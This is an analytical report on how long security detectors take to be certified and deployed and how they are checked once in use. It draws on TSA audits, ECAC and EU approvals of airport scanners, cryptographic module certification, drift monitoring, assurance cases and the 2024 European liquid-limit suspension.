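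Once someone evades a detection system, shared tools and advice determine how quickly others can do the same. Among children who told BMG Research they had got round an age check, half had learned how from friends their own age and 21% had worked it out themselves. AVPA told Ofcom that social media posts had led to copycat attempts. Phishing kits spread methods even more efficiently because buyers don't have to understand the methods to use them. Oest and colleagues found such kits behind some of the largest and longest campaigns. A terrorist group that shared its methods this openly would also reveal them to the intelligence services.

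The consequences of being caught affect how quickly adversaries adapt, because they limit how many attempts people are willing to make. Only 6% of the children who had got round an age check said that none of the possible risks applied to them, yet the rest had gone ahead too. Asked what would put them off, 44% chose checks that were harder to beat, 40% a permanent ban and 39% a message to their parents. A child who fails today can usually try again at once, but a bomber who fails may be imprisoned or killed, so an attempt makes sense only after enough preparation to make success likely. This preparation, which defenders cannot see, probably takes up most of the adaptation time in aviation.

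These conditions depend on where a detector is used, and they can change while the model stays the same. Suppose an authority certifies face-matching software for border gates, where every failed attempt takes place in front of an officer, and the developer then sells the same software in a banking app. People can try to fool the app at home as often as it allows. How long the software withstood attacks at the border would not indicate how long it will withstand them in the app, and anything adversaries learn from the app could help them defeat the software sooner at the border too.

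## Audits and official records of how long certification takes

Even a slow approval process might keep up with aviation's adversaries if they take years to adapt. Aviation also has the best official record of certification lag, because government auditors have tracked American screening equipment from the writing of a standard to its use in airports.

### The American process, step by step

TSA's process for a new explosive begins with sampling and scanning the material to determine the values in a detection standard. According to GAO, scientists at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, also work out how much of the material would endanger an aircraft. TSA then checks whether the scanners already in airports can find it. TSA writes a detection standard either way, but doesn't order new software if the existing scanners can find the material.

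After a standard is approved, TSA decides separately whether to obtain and install equipment that meets it. If TSA goes ahead, it turns the standard into requirements for manufacturers, who develop new software or machines. TSA then requires three rounds of testing.

| Round | Where | What the testers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | DHS's Transportation Security Laboratory | Whether the product detects each category of explosive often enough |
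| Integration | TSA's Systems Integration Facility | Reliability, availability and ease of maintenance |
| Operational testing | Selected airports | Effectiveness, suitability and resistance to cyberattack in realistic conditions |

Before the certification round, the laboratory runs practice tests and tells manufacturers where their detection software is strong or weak. After the operational round, TSA can buy the product and send it to airports. It tests units when they leave the factory and again after installation.

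In a 2011 audit of hold-baggage scanners, GAO and TSA disagreed about when a requirement had been implemented. TSA officials considered it implemented once they had certified a machine that met it, while GAO considered it implemented only once TSA had also bought the machines and deployed them nationwide. A lag measured TSA's way would leave out the time taken to buy and deploy the machines.

### Two to seven years

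The range of two to seven years in GAO's 2019 audit leaves out one kind of X-ray machine, which TSA was deploying continuously.

Standard 5.0 for explosives trace detectors, which analyse residue that staff collect with a swab, allows a comparison between two manufacturers. Both only had to update the software on existing detectors, but development and deployment took four years for one and seven for the other. The standard and the agency were the same for both, so they can't explain the three-year difference. GAO doesn't say whether the slower company lost time in development, testing or roll-out. Seven years may also slightly overstate the lag after approval, because TSA approved the standard in December 2012 and all its trace detectors met it by August 2019, six years and eight months later.

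The record for body scanners covers four standards.

| Standard | Approved | Deployment | Scanners at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | October 2010 | Began in August 2011 | 736 |
| 4.1 | January 2012 | October 2014 to September 2017 | 213 |
| 4.3 | February 2016 | None by August 2019 | 0 |
| 4.3.1 | August 2016 | None by August 2019 | 0 |

The ten months between the approval and first use of standard 3.3 are misleadingly short because officials signed it late. A year after the deployment of standard 4.1 ended, only 213 of TSA's 949 body scanners met it. The other 78% still met the 2010 standard. Officials said the roll-out took three years partly because growing passenger numbers had increased demand for scanners, which suggests that many of the new machines were additions, not replacements.

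When GAO reported, TSA had not deployed anything to meet the two standards from 2016 because the manufacturer could not develop the technology, so the lag had no end date.

### The age of the standards in use

In August 2019, all of TSA's fully deployed equipment met standards approved between 2006 and 2012. The unit counts in this table are from September 2018.

| Equipment | Units | Approval of the standard it met | Newer standards not yet fully in use |
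|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled-liquid scanners | 1,619 | December 2006 | 2 |
| Hold-baggage scanners | 1,658 | January 2010 | 3 |
| X-ray machines for cabin bags | 2,211 | April or December 2010, depending on the manufacturer | 2 |
| Body scanners | 949 | October 2010 or January 2012 | 2 |
| Trace detectors | 5,855 | December 2012 | 2 |

The last column overstates the security gap. TSA writes some standards ahead of the available technology, to show manufacturers what to aim for and to justify research. Other standards add little. For example, the bottled-liquid scanners already had most of the capabilities in the standard TSA approved for them in 2017, so officials decided not to act on it. TSA had not acted on the 2012 standard for the same scanners either. By 2019 officials expected a new technology to replace the scanners, but nobody knew why TSA had not acted when the standard was new,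 and no document explained it.

The approval dates may also make some equipment look more modern than it was. Officials told GAO that when TSA approved the January 2010 standard, the hold-baggage scanners in airports already had the capabilities it required, because they met a comparable Federal Aviation Administration standard. The FAA had set its requirements for these machines in 1998, so part of what the table dates to 2010 may reflect a much older view of the threat.

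GAO's 2011 audit found that TSA revised its requirements for hold-baggage scanners in November 2005 but did not begin deploying scanners that met them until 2009. In January 2011, some scanners operated at the 2005 level and the rest still operated at the 1998 level. The public version of the audit omits the number in each group because DHS considered it sensitive. TSA had 1,938 of these machines in airports at the time and another 359 in warehouses.

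TSA approved a stricter standard for hold-baggage scanners in April 2014. In 2019, officials expected the whole fleet to meet it by September 2023, more than nine years after approval.

### Where the time goes

Laboratory testing accounts for a fairly small part of these delays. In 2016, laboratory tests of body scanners took about 4.5 to 7.5 months, and repeat tests took less than 1.5 months. Even 7.5 months would be less than a quarter of the 33 months between the approval of body-scanner standard 4.1 and its first use in an airport, and halving that time would have saved less than four months. These figures exclude integration tests and airport trials, so the share for all testing would be higher.

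Some of the time goes into collecting data before there is any product to test. Manufacturers can't write detection software for a material without measurements of it, and the laboratory needs the same measurements to design its tests. When TSA revised its requirements for hold-baggage scanners again in January 2010, some of the explosives on the new list were so unstable that scientists needed special procedures to handle them. TSA had already started the process of buying 260 new scanners, at an estimated cost of $256 million. GAO found that running the purchase and the data collection at the same time complicated both and delayed the purchase by more than seven months. It recommended finishing the data collection first, which should prevent rework but also means that one slow measurement can delay every later step.

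Some of the scanners still operating at the 1998 level in 2011 already contained software that met the 2005 requirements, but TSA had not switched it on. Faster laboratory testing could not have shortened this delay. Officials wanted to compare false alarm rates at the two levels first, because staff have to resolve every alarm and airports might have needed more staff. They postponed the comparison because they expected a computer-modelling project to change the requirements again. That project started in 2007 and was still unfinished in April 2011. For more than five years, TSA had no firm date for deciding whether airports could cope with the 2005-level software.

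TSA also stopped an update to its body scanners because of concerns about airport operations. In 2016 it installed an algorithm aimed at one specific threat on a limited number of machines, tested the effect on operations, and decided not to install it on the rest. The decision may have been reasonable, since too many alarms can overwhelm operators and make screening worse. But GAO found no record of how TSA had weighed the added protection against the disruption.

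A new detector may also depend on older equipment. Airport staff use trace detectors to resolve alarms from hold-baggage scanners, but in 2011 TSA did not require the trace detectors to recognise every explosive on the scanners' new list. TSA therefore needed additional equipment or new procedures to get the full benefit of the new scanners, and its acquisition strategy didn't specify either. A scanner's certificate covers only the scanner, so it can be certified well before the whole screening process can deal with the new threat.

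### CT scanners and the 2042 date

Funding largely determines how quickly the newest American checkpoint equipment is deployed. Computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image of a bag, which staff can rotate on a screen. TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that the agency had deployed 968 of them by April 2025 (McNeill, 2025). A year earlier, McNeill's predecessor had told Congress that full deployment would take 2,263 scanners, Passenger Terminal Today reported. If that total still holds, TSA had deployed about 43% of the scanners it needs.

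Sources disagree about when TSA will finish deploying CT scanners and the machines that check identity documents. McNeill told a hearing in January 2026 that, at the current pace of funding, TSA would finish deploying the scanners in 2042 and the identity machines in 2049 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, & S&T*, 2026). The airport executives' association AAAE also gives 2042 for CT scanners in *TSA Testifies About Its Priorities Before the House Homeland Security Committee* (2026), but describes the 2049 technology as biometric. Sununu, the head of the main American airline association, instead gave 2049 for CT scanners and 2042 for the identity machines in *TSA Modernization* (2026).

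Sununu almost certainly swapped the dates. The record of an earlier House hearing (U.S. Congress) lists them in McNeill's order, and GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) puts full deployment of the identity machines in September 2049. TSA originally planned to finish deploying them in September 2022, so the programme has slipped by 27 years.

The same GAO assessment lists the CT programme as having reached full operational capability in September 2023, two years ahead of its original plan. This milestone covers only the programme's first stage, so it is consistent with the 2042 date. The first stage comprised 910 scanners, according to another report by Passenger Terminal Today.

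The end date depends on the budget. Congress provided about $105 million for the scanners in each of two earlier years, and TSA's head said that this level of funding would have completed the roll-out by 2036, according to Defense Daily. Sununu reported TSA's view that adequate funding could bring the date forward to 2029, although government shutdowns have since caused further delay. TSA would need to install about 75 scanners a year to finish the remaining 1,295 by 2042, or about 290 a year to finish by 2029, with the same certification process in either case.

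The remaining scanners would cost roughly $300 million to buy at the 2019 contract price of about $233,000 each. The full cost would be much higher, since purchases made up only 38% of TSA's 2018 estimate for the programme, which also covered installation, testing and maintenance. McNeill (2026) argued in written testimony, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, that investment had not kept pace with technology or with the threat. Congress has reserved $250 million a year for hold-baggage equipment since 2004, and in recent years has diverted about $1.6 billion a year in passenger security fees to reducing the deficit. TSA and the airlines want those fees spent on aviation security, so they have reason to stress funding over other causes of delay.

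The 2042 date is also a poor guide to which threats the scanners will detect by then, because TSA can update the software on installed machines. The first CT scanners that TSA tested at checkpoints met an April 2014 standard originally written for ordinary X-ray machines, and the agency planned a more demanding one. Airports still waiting for CT scanners have to rely on the older X-ray machines.

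Checks have sometimes been incomplete even when deployment was slow. HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* reports the DHS inspector general's finding that the department let TSA deploy CT scanners that did not meet all of their key performance requirements. DHS also failed to assess an upgrade to the scanners' detection before TSA added it. The inspector general warned that TSA could spend another $700 million or more on scanners that might never fully meet its needs.

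These newer official figures give the number of machines but not the standard each one meets, which was the most useful part of GAO's 2019 audit. Results from the checkpoints are also secret. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 on a classified audit in which the inspector general's staff had tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past screeners. The audit raised serious concerns, and the agency had not responded to it five months later. At the January hearing, McNeill had agreed with the inspector general's findings and said that TSA already knew about the problems. There are good reasons to keep such results from adversaries, but the secrecy also prevents the public from judging the scanners in use, even though it has a date for the last one.

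### Europe's list of tested configurations

ECAC's shared laboratory programme, the Common Evaluation Process, exists so that each country does not have to test every product itself. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom take part as contributing authorities. Their test centres follow common methods, and a management group reviews the results before ECAC adds a product to its public list, which it usually updates every three months. TSA joined as an associated authority in June 2025. This may eventually reduce duplicate testing across the Atlantic, although a product that passes in Europe still has to meet TSA's requirements.

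Since January 2020, the European Commission has treated ECAC's evaluation, which is not itself a certification, as a precondition for EU approval. Equipment that passes automatically becomes eligible for that approval and for a marking called the "EU Stamp". The United Kingdom's Department for Transport publishes a separate list of cabin-baggage scanners that it has approved against C3, the current European standard for explosives detection.

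Manufacturers and the trade press call the result a certification. SeeTrue described its software as "ECAC-certified", and Smiths Detection (2026) announced an ECAC certification on 21 April, eleven days after ECAC gave notice of the result. After such an announcement, an airport may still have to wait for its national authority, then buy and install the software.

ECAC's list shows how the first two AI products of this kind progressed in 2026.

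| Date | Change to the list |
|---|---|
| 7 January | SeeTrue's software appears as the only entry |
| 6 February | ECAC corrects SeeTrue's entry |
| 10 April | Smiths Detection's software appears, for one scanner model |
| 20 May | ECAC accepts a change to the Smiths configuration that does not affect detection |
| 28 July | ECAC updates the Smiths entry, which now covers two scanner models and two algorithm versions |

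The Smiths product had an approved configuration for a second scanner model within four months of its first listing, so small extensions can be approved much faster than one would expect from the American figures. But ECAC doesn't publish when developers submitted their software or when testing began, so nobody can calculate from the list how long either product spent in the laboratory. The list also omits national approval dates, though it does identify exact software versions. The American audits report durations, but most of the technical detail is secret.

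ECAC defines a configuration precisely, down to the part numbers of the approved trays. In January, it listed one of SeeTrue's three approved trays as part number 42112482, and in February it corrected the number to 101019470. ECAC marked the change as an amendment of a typing error or similar mistake, so the software did not need another test.

A scanner can need a separate entry in ECAC's list when it is used with a different tray. In March 2018 ECAC gave notice of a result for the Analogic ConneCT scanner with version 9.07 of its algorithm and a tray now sold by Daifuku. The same scanner and algorithm with a Herbert tray did not appear in the list until that December, nine months later. An airport with Herbert trays could not rely on the March result, even though its scanner and software were identical. The list doesn't show whether testing took those nine months or Analogic applied later.

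New software versions can also follow each other fairly quickly. For Analogic's SeleCT hold-baggage scanner, ECAC gave notice of algorithm version 12.02.30 in July 2025 and version 12.02.34 in February 2026, less than seven months later. Suppose adversaries took two years on average to beat a version (an invented figure), had no head start, and had to begin again with each new one. Under the average-detection formula, a version that served for seven months would be unbeaten for about 87% of that time, compared with only 28% for one that served for seven years, the longest delay in GAO's range. This benefit depends on airports installing each version when it appears and on the new version defeating the adversaries' existing methods, and neither is certain for a small change in version number.

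A shortage of laboratory capacity does not seem to have been the main obstacle in Europe, at least in 2022. That October, the test centres reviewed their capacity up to mid-2023 and found enough for every test manufacturers had requested, according to ECAC's *CEP participating test centres review ongoing tests and test centre allocation* (2022). The review doesn't show how long products stayed in the laboratory, or how many manufacturers had delayed a request because of the cost.

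### What a patch does to a certificate

The same conflict between a fixed configuration and a changing threat exists in certification schemes for other security products. It is easier to see there because developers of encryption software and similar products often have to fix a newly discovered weakness immediately.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests a module and sends its report to a validation programme run by the two governments. The programme reviews the report and issues a certificate that normally lasts five years. The wait for review became so long that in 2024 the programme began issuing two-year interim certificates to reduce the backlog.

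Each certificate applies to a particular version of the module. If the developer patches the module, the new version is not validated until the programme accepts the change. Fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities can follow a shorter route, but it still takes time. American federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so an agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known weakness and a repaired version without a certificate.

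The European Union's scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is based on Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. Its certificates also last up to five years, unless a national authority agrees to a longer period. EUCC handles urgent patches differently, because a developer can have its patching process evaluated together with the product. If a critical vulnerability then appears, the developer may release the fix while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product, so users get the repair sooner but temporarily run a version that has not been fully checked.

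## Checking a certified detector while it is in use

An operator may use a certified detector for many years after the laboratory tested it. Someone then has to check whether it still finds threats at the required rate, because in ordinary use a missed threat raises no alarm and nobody records it.

### Why daily operation reveals so little

In an invented example, a checkpoint screens 10,000 bags a day, and one bag in ten million contains a real threat. A threat then arrives about once every 1,000 days. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, staff deal with about 500,000 false alarms in that time. Nobody would notice if the detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, because the expected number of real threats detected over those 1,000 days would fall only from 0.9 to 0.5.

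By the earlier calculation, showing a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 threats without a miss. That many threats would take about 160 years to arrive at this checkpoint, and someone would still have to tell the staff whether any had got through.

Combining records from many airports gives larger counts, but it doesn't explain why a count changed. In 2019 TSA reported screening about 5.1 million carry-on bags a day, according to GAO. At the same invented rate, those bags would contain about 186 threats a year, and a detector with a 90% detection rate would find about 168 of them. If the number found dropped to 84 the next year, the detector might have become half as effective, or half as many people might have tried to carry a threat through. The records include only the threats found, so they can't separate the two explanations.

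### What certification and calibration leave untested

TSA officials told GAO that certification before deployment and regular calibration at the airport were enough to show that equipment was working as intended. To calibrate a hold-baggage scanner, an officer runs a kit containing items of various densities through it and checks that the screen displays them correctly. GAO concluded that neither procedure shows whether a deployed machine still meets its detection requirements. Certification comes too early to reveal later decline, and a scanner can pass calibration after its detection has got worse.

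In laboratory tests in 2015 and 2016, some certified airport trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners fell short of the required detection rate for certain explosives, exceeded the permitted false alarm rate, or both. One trace detector had a detection rate far below the requirement. DHS began the tests after its inspector general's covert tests had exposed weaknesses at checkpoints. The results show that certified equipment can fall below its standard, but GAO does not report what share of the units failed, so it is unclear how often this happens.

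Officials introduced tighter controls on maintenance, but TSA did not test units after deployment, so it couldn't tell whether the controls had worked. Officials also argued that if one layer of security failed, the others would still protect passengers, which is reasonable only if someone checks those layers too.

TSA knew even less about its body scanners. The DHS inspector general's *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020) found that TSA had not assessed the scanners' detection rate since deploying them. By then it had 962 scanners, which had cost about $126 million. They met their target of being available 98.5% of the time, but a scanner can be available and still miss more threats than it should.

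### TSA's periodic reviews

In 2019 GAO recommended that TSA develop a process for checking detection after deployment and then carry it out. TSA has largely developed the process but is still working on carrying it out.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | TSA adopts a policy requiring a first review 6 to 12 months after a technology enters use, and periodic reviews after that |
| May 2023 | TSA has completed two first reviews and one periodic review |
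| December 2023 | TSA revises the policy so that periodic reviews must assess effectiveness and normally take place every two to three years |
| February 2026 | TSA tells GAO that it has carried out test plans for body scanners and CT scanners |

The 2020 policy set no clear interval for periodic reviews, and GAO told Congress in October 2023 that managers could complete one by examining documents. The 2023 revision fixed the main gaps, although managers may still change the interval if they justify the change and a senior official approves. If reviews are two to three years apart and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between them, it goes undiscovered for 12 to 18 months on average.

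TSA told DHS OIG that it expected to have a monitoring plan for body scanners by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it had built and tried a test kit, but a joint committee of industry and government had not yet approved the pass mark.

GAO considers the recommendation to develop a process complete, but in February 2026, more than six years after the audit, it still listed the recommendation to carry out that process as only partly addressed. TSA had promised results for body scanners and CT scanners, which GAO had not yet assessed. GAO wanted evidence that the tests measure detection performance and that the reports contain enough data. Its more detailed criticisms are not public because TSA considers the review reports sensitive.

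### Image quality as a substitute for explosives

TSA cannot bring live explosives into an airport to test a scanner, and large installed machines are hard to move to a laboratory, so it checks these machines mainly by measuring image quality. The laboratory first tests a scanner with explosives and measures how clearly it shows a standard test object. Staff later scan the same kind of object at the airport. If the image is as good as before and the software has not changed, the scanner should still detect the threats in the original test.

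GAO sets two conditions for this substitute. TSA must link the image measurements to laboratory tests with live explosives, and it must determine a numerical limit for how poor an image can get before detection suffers. Suppose the laboratory finds that a scanner meets its standard until image noise rises by 20%. An airport scanner with 25% more image noise would then fail, even though nobody had tested it with an explosive. Without the laboratory tests, TSA would know only that the image had changed.

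TSA did not meet these conditions when it tested a CT scanner for air cargo between January 2020 and April 2021. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* reports that the agency relied on a test kit from the scanner's manufacturer without independently confirming that the kit would reveal every way the scanner's performance could decline. TSA also collected none of the kit's underlying measurements. TSA officials said this was unnecessary because the government laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but the laboratory's officials told GAO that they do not certify test kits. TSA later said it would use an independently validated kit, but GAO was still waiting to discuss those plans when it last updated its notes in early 2023.

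Even a validated image test can detect only wear and similar faults. A scanner can produce a perfect image of a new explosive and still miss it because nobody has trained the software to recognise that material. Passing the test therefore supports the original certificate's evidence about listed threats, but the test cannot detect adversarial adaptation.

### Covert tests and inserted threat images

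Covert testers can carry a simulated threat that is not yet in any standard, so their tests can reveal weaknesses that an image-quality test would miss. But they test the whole checkpoint, so a failure may be caused by the scanner, the officer or the procedure. According to DHS OIG, TSA did not design its covert tests around the detection standard for body scanners, and tests run by individual airports measured how well officers resolved alarms.

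Covert tests are also too few for a precise estimate. If testers make 30 attempts and the checkpoint stops 24, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. Such a test can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show that a detector's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%.

Threat image projection gives far more data. The system adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and logs whether the officer reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more of the inserted images also did better in covert tests with real prohibited items. An earlier study had found this relationship in only one of two sets of data, so the larger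 study is useful support for the method.

Each officer needs to see many images for the score to mean much. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough. If r is the reliability of one test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

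kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability rises to 0.82 with 200 images and to 0.90 with 400. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual officer. At the airport in the study, 2.9% of bags received an inserted image, so an officer had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 inserted images.

These scores all measure the performance of officers. The X-ray machines in the study had no automated explosives detection, and showing an officer an extra image would not test a detection model. An operator could test the model by adding the image before the software analyses the bag, but the quality of the insertion would then matter more. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that inserted images can contain visual flaws or show implausible situations.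 A model might react to those flaws instead of the weapon.

The method also depends on a library of images of known threats. The airport in the study replaced at least 10% of its images each year. At that minimum rate, replacing them all would take about ten years, so operators would need to add images of new threats much sooner than the schedule requires.

### Later labels and drift alarms

Some detectors examine things that an operator can keep. An email provider can store a file, scan it again a month later with better software, and count how many malicious files the first scan missed. Joyce and colleagues used this kind of delay to find malware that antivirus products had initially passed. An airport can store its X-ray images and run newer software on them, but if the old and new versions disagree, nobody can check which was right because the bag has gone.

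Later labels also leave out misses that nobody discovers, so they tend to make a detector look better than it is. To avoid this, an operator can examine a random sample of accepted items more thoroughly. This works well for bank accounts or files, where fakes may be fairly common, but it would be almost useless at the invented checkpoint, where staff might search ten million bags by hand to find one threat.

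Drift alarms, which need no labels, compare recent data with data from an earlier period and alert the operator when the difference exceeds a limit. Suppose the checkpoint's 70,000 bags a week normally produce about 3,500 false alarms, and chance alone rarely moves the total by more than 170. If a popular new laptop raises the false alarm rate to 6%, the weekly total rises to about 4,200 and the operator will know something has changed. Ten smugglers in the same week could change the total by no more than ten, so a drift alarm will miss them, especially if the model scores their bags much as it scores ordinary ones.

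Mishra and Stamp tested drift triggers on batches that contained only malware. Drift would be harder to detect at a checkpoint, where harmless bags make up practically all the data. An operator should also investigate when alarms become rarer, because in the LAMDA malware tests false alarms fell while detection got worse.

### Assurance cases with triggers and owners

None of these checks is complete, so an operator needs to know which assumptions each one supports and which remain untested. The operator can record this in an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) surveys ways to produce such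 evidence and covers monitoring and updating a model after it enters use.

Under the framework, whether a system is accepted depends on whether it remains effective and its risks remain acceptable. Its developers must plan how to monitor it and when to reassess it. The system is reassessed at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a risk that the original assessment may have missed. For a detector, the plan should also state what the developers assumed about adversaries. Each assumption needs a trigger (an observable event that would cast doubt on it) and an owner who must respond when the trigger occurs.

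Consider an invented bank that uses a certified liveness check when customers open accounts through its app. The bank claims that the check stops at least 90% of attempts to use a fake face. Its assurance case might include these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence at approval | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers show a fake to the camera and do not bypass it | None, since the certificate covers only presentation attacks | One confirmed injection attack | Bank's fraud team |
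| Their masks and pictures are no better than the laboratory's | Test report for each kind of artefact | A new kind succeeds against any of the vendor's customers | Vendor |
| Each applicant has at most three attempts | Settings in the app | Someone changes the limit, or one device is linked to many applications | Bank's app team |
| The app uses the tested version and threshold | Configuration record | Any change to either | Bank's app team |

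The first row shows a gap even before anyone has attacked the bank. The bank should get an injection test or add another safeguard before it relies on this assumption.

The bank also has to check its main claim. Suppose that in three months it confirms 900 blocked fakes and accepts 100,000 customers. The bank later learns from complaints and fraud investigations that 50 of those customers had used a fake face. The detection rate appears to be 900 out of 950, or about 95%, well above the claimed rate.

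The bank then chooses 2,000 of the accepted customers at random, checks their identities by another method and finds four fakes. This suggests about 200 fakes among all 100,000, so the detection rate is closer to 900 out of 1,100, or 82%. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is about 64% to 94%. The claim could still be true, but the bank has much less reason to believe it than the complaints suggested. The random check can also catch fakes made by a method nobody thought to include in the table.

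The bank must decide how many fakes in the sample should prompt a review. If the true detection rate is exactly 90%, a sample of 2,000 will contain two fakes on average. With a trigger of four fakes, the bank will start an unnecessary review about 14% of the time. If the true rate is 82%, the bank will fail to start a needed review about 43% of the time with the same trigger. A sample of 10,000 and a trigger of 15 fakes reduce these error rates to about 8% and 10%, but the bank has to ask five times as many customers to prove their identity again.

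Kapusta and colleagues describe their process only in outline and say that developers need more detail to apply it. They let each organisation choose its own thresholds and assign responsibility for each task. A bank could therefore produce an assurance case that looks complete but whose triggers are too vague to require action, or whose owners have no authority to change the app.

### Who carries the risk between reviews

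Passengers and bank customers may suffer when a detector fails, but the maker, the operator and the authority determine how long the weakness lasts. The maker may hear about failures at several customers, the operator knows how its staff use the product, and the authority may have intelligence about new threats. Each also has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness, because admitting it could reduce the maker's sales, force the operator to add slower checks, or reveal something the authority wants to hide.

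TSA writes the American standards, buys the equipment and runs most checkpoints, so much of the risk falls on one agency. DHS OIG (2021) found that TSA had to arrange an upgrade almost immediately after buying CT scanners. TSA also depends on contractors for repairs, and Security Magazine reports an audit that found TSA's oversight too weak for the agency to be sure that routine maintenance was taking place. When a contractor neglects a machine, the machine's certificate remains valid and TSA continues to rely on it.

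Combining these responsibilities does not guarantee that information reaches the people who need it. After the covert tests behind the inspector general's classified report of November 2025, DHS allowed only 13 people to see one key finding, and none of them led TSA, according to CBS News. The restriction prevented auditors from working with TSA on the corrections it had to make, so the inspector general asked DHS to lift it. The formal response was due within 90 days but was still missing in March 2026. Kristi Noem, who headed DHS when it imposed the restriction, had testified that all the report's recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this.

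The public can do little to press for a fix when test results are secret. Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* describes a separate set of covert tests, reported in September 2026, of how well checkpoints detect fraudulent identity documents. The inspector general made six recommendations. TSA rejected one, and two remained unresolved. The underlying findings were not public.

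An independent tester could reduce reliance on organisations with a stake in the result. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026) describes how National Safe Skies Alliance, a federally funded non-profit, runs long-term evaluations of equipment that American airports own. The Alliance tracks each device's performance over its life, but it works mainly on perimeter security and access control, not TSA's baggage scanners.

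Responsibilities are more divided in Europe, where ECAC evaluates a scanner, a national authority approves it and an airport may buy and run it. Banks and websites also buy detection products that others have tested. When people bypassed British age checks in 2025, the vendors' association blamed services that had weakened the safeguards. A contract could settle some of these disputes in advance by requiring the maker to report failures at other customers within days and the operator to pay for random checks. The authority would also need a duty to pass on intelligence about new threats, which the maker and the operator cannot be expected to have.

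## Approval with conditions and pre-agreed changes

When a certified detector turns out to miss threats it should find, the authority can withdraw its approval, which takes the detector out of use at once, or leave the approval unchanged until the maker has a fix. Conditional certification is a middle option, in which the approval continues only while stated conditions hold, such as a limit on use, an extra check or an expiry date. European regulators chose this option in 2024 for the newest airport cabin-bag scanners.

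### The liquid limit on European scanners

The EU's C3 standard is for scanners that can examine a cabin bag with liquids and laptops still inside. Airports with approved C3 scanners could stop enforcing the 100 ml limit on liquid containers, which governments introduced in 2006 after British authorities uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic flights. The European Commission had granted its approval, the EU Stamp, based on ECAC's test reports, to scanners including Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX with version 20-50-00 of its detection algorithm.

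The European Commission suspended that approval in April 2024. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024), technical information showed that the configuration did not perform as required on liquids. Airports could keep using it if no container held more than 330 ml. ECAC had listed the configuration 38 months earlier. The decision doesn't reveal how the problem was discovered or whether the scanner had been weak from the start.

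More than one configuration soon proved to be affected. In June the British government told airports with the new scanners to restore the 100 ml limit. In July the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) imposed the same limit on every C3 configuration approved by then, because information validated by ECAC states and laboratories showed that the existing configurations needed improvement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2109* (2024) repealed the April suspension on the same day, since the general limit now covered that scanner too.

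| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | ECAC gives notice of the result for algorithm 20-50-00 |
| 23 April 2024 | The Commission suspends its approval and sets a 330 ml limit |
| June 2024 | The UK restores its 100 ml limit |
| 29 July 2024 | The Commission adopts a 100 ml limit for all approved C3 scanners |
| 1 September 2024 | The EU limit takes effect |
| 31 March 2025 | ECAC adopts an exceptional procedure for accepting outside test results |
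| April 2025 | The UK recertifies the Smiths scanner |
| 25 June 2025 | ECAC receives Smiths Detection's request under the new procedure |
| 18 July 2025 | ECAC receives the test reports |
| 25 July 2025 | ECAC endorses algorithm 20-71-00 for containers of up to 2 litres |

Passenger Terminal Today's *EC reinstates liquid rules for airports* reports that the Commission called the limit a precaution that addressed a temporary technical issue and was "not in response to any new threat". The case shows how fast regulators can restrict a faulty detector and approve a corrected one. If the Commission is right, adversarial adaptation played no part, so the case can't show how well regulators keep up with adversaries.

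The restriction took effect 34 days after the Commission adopted it, and ECAC endorsed the first revised configuration almost eleven months later. ECAC took only a week after receiving the test reports, which the UK submitted on behalf of five European countries and the United States. The rest of the time was spent revising the software, testing it and agreeing on a procedure, but the published dates don't show how long each step took. On 24 July, the day before the endorsement, a Commission spokeswoman was still waiting for ECAC's conclusions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission awaiting conclusions of European Civil Aviation Conference*.

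Passengers then had to wait for the airports to lift the limit. *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules* (Connor, 2025) reports that about 700 CT scanners were in use or being installed in 21 EU countries, and that each airport could decide whether to lift the limit. Munich postponed the necessary software upgrade to avoid disrupting the summer season. Frankfurt had the new scanners in 40 of its nearly 190 lanes and kept the old rule, because passengers couldn't know in advance which lane they would use. Shannon lifted its limit only on 7 September 2026, after upgrading scanners it had installed in 2021, according to *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (Corry, 2026).

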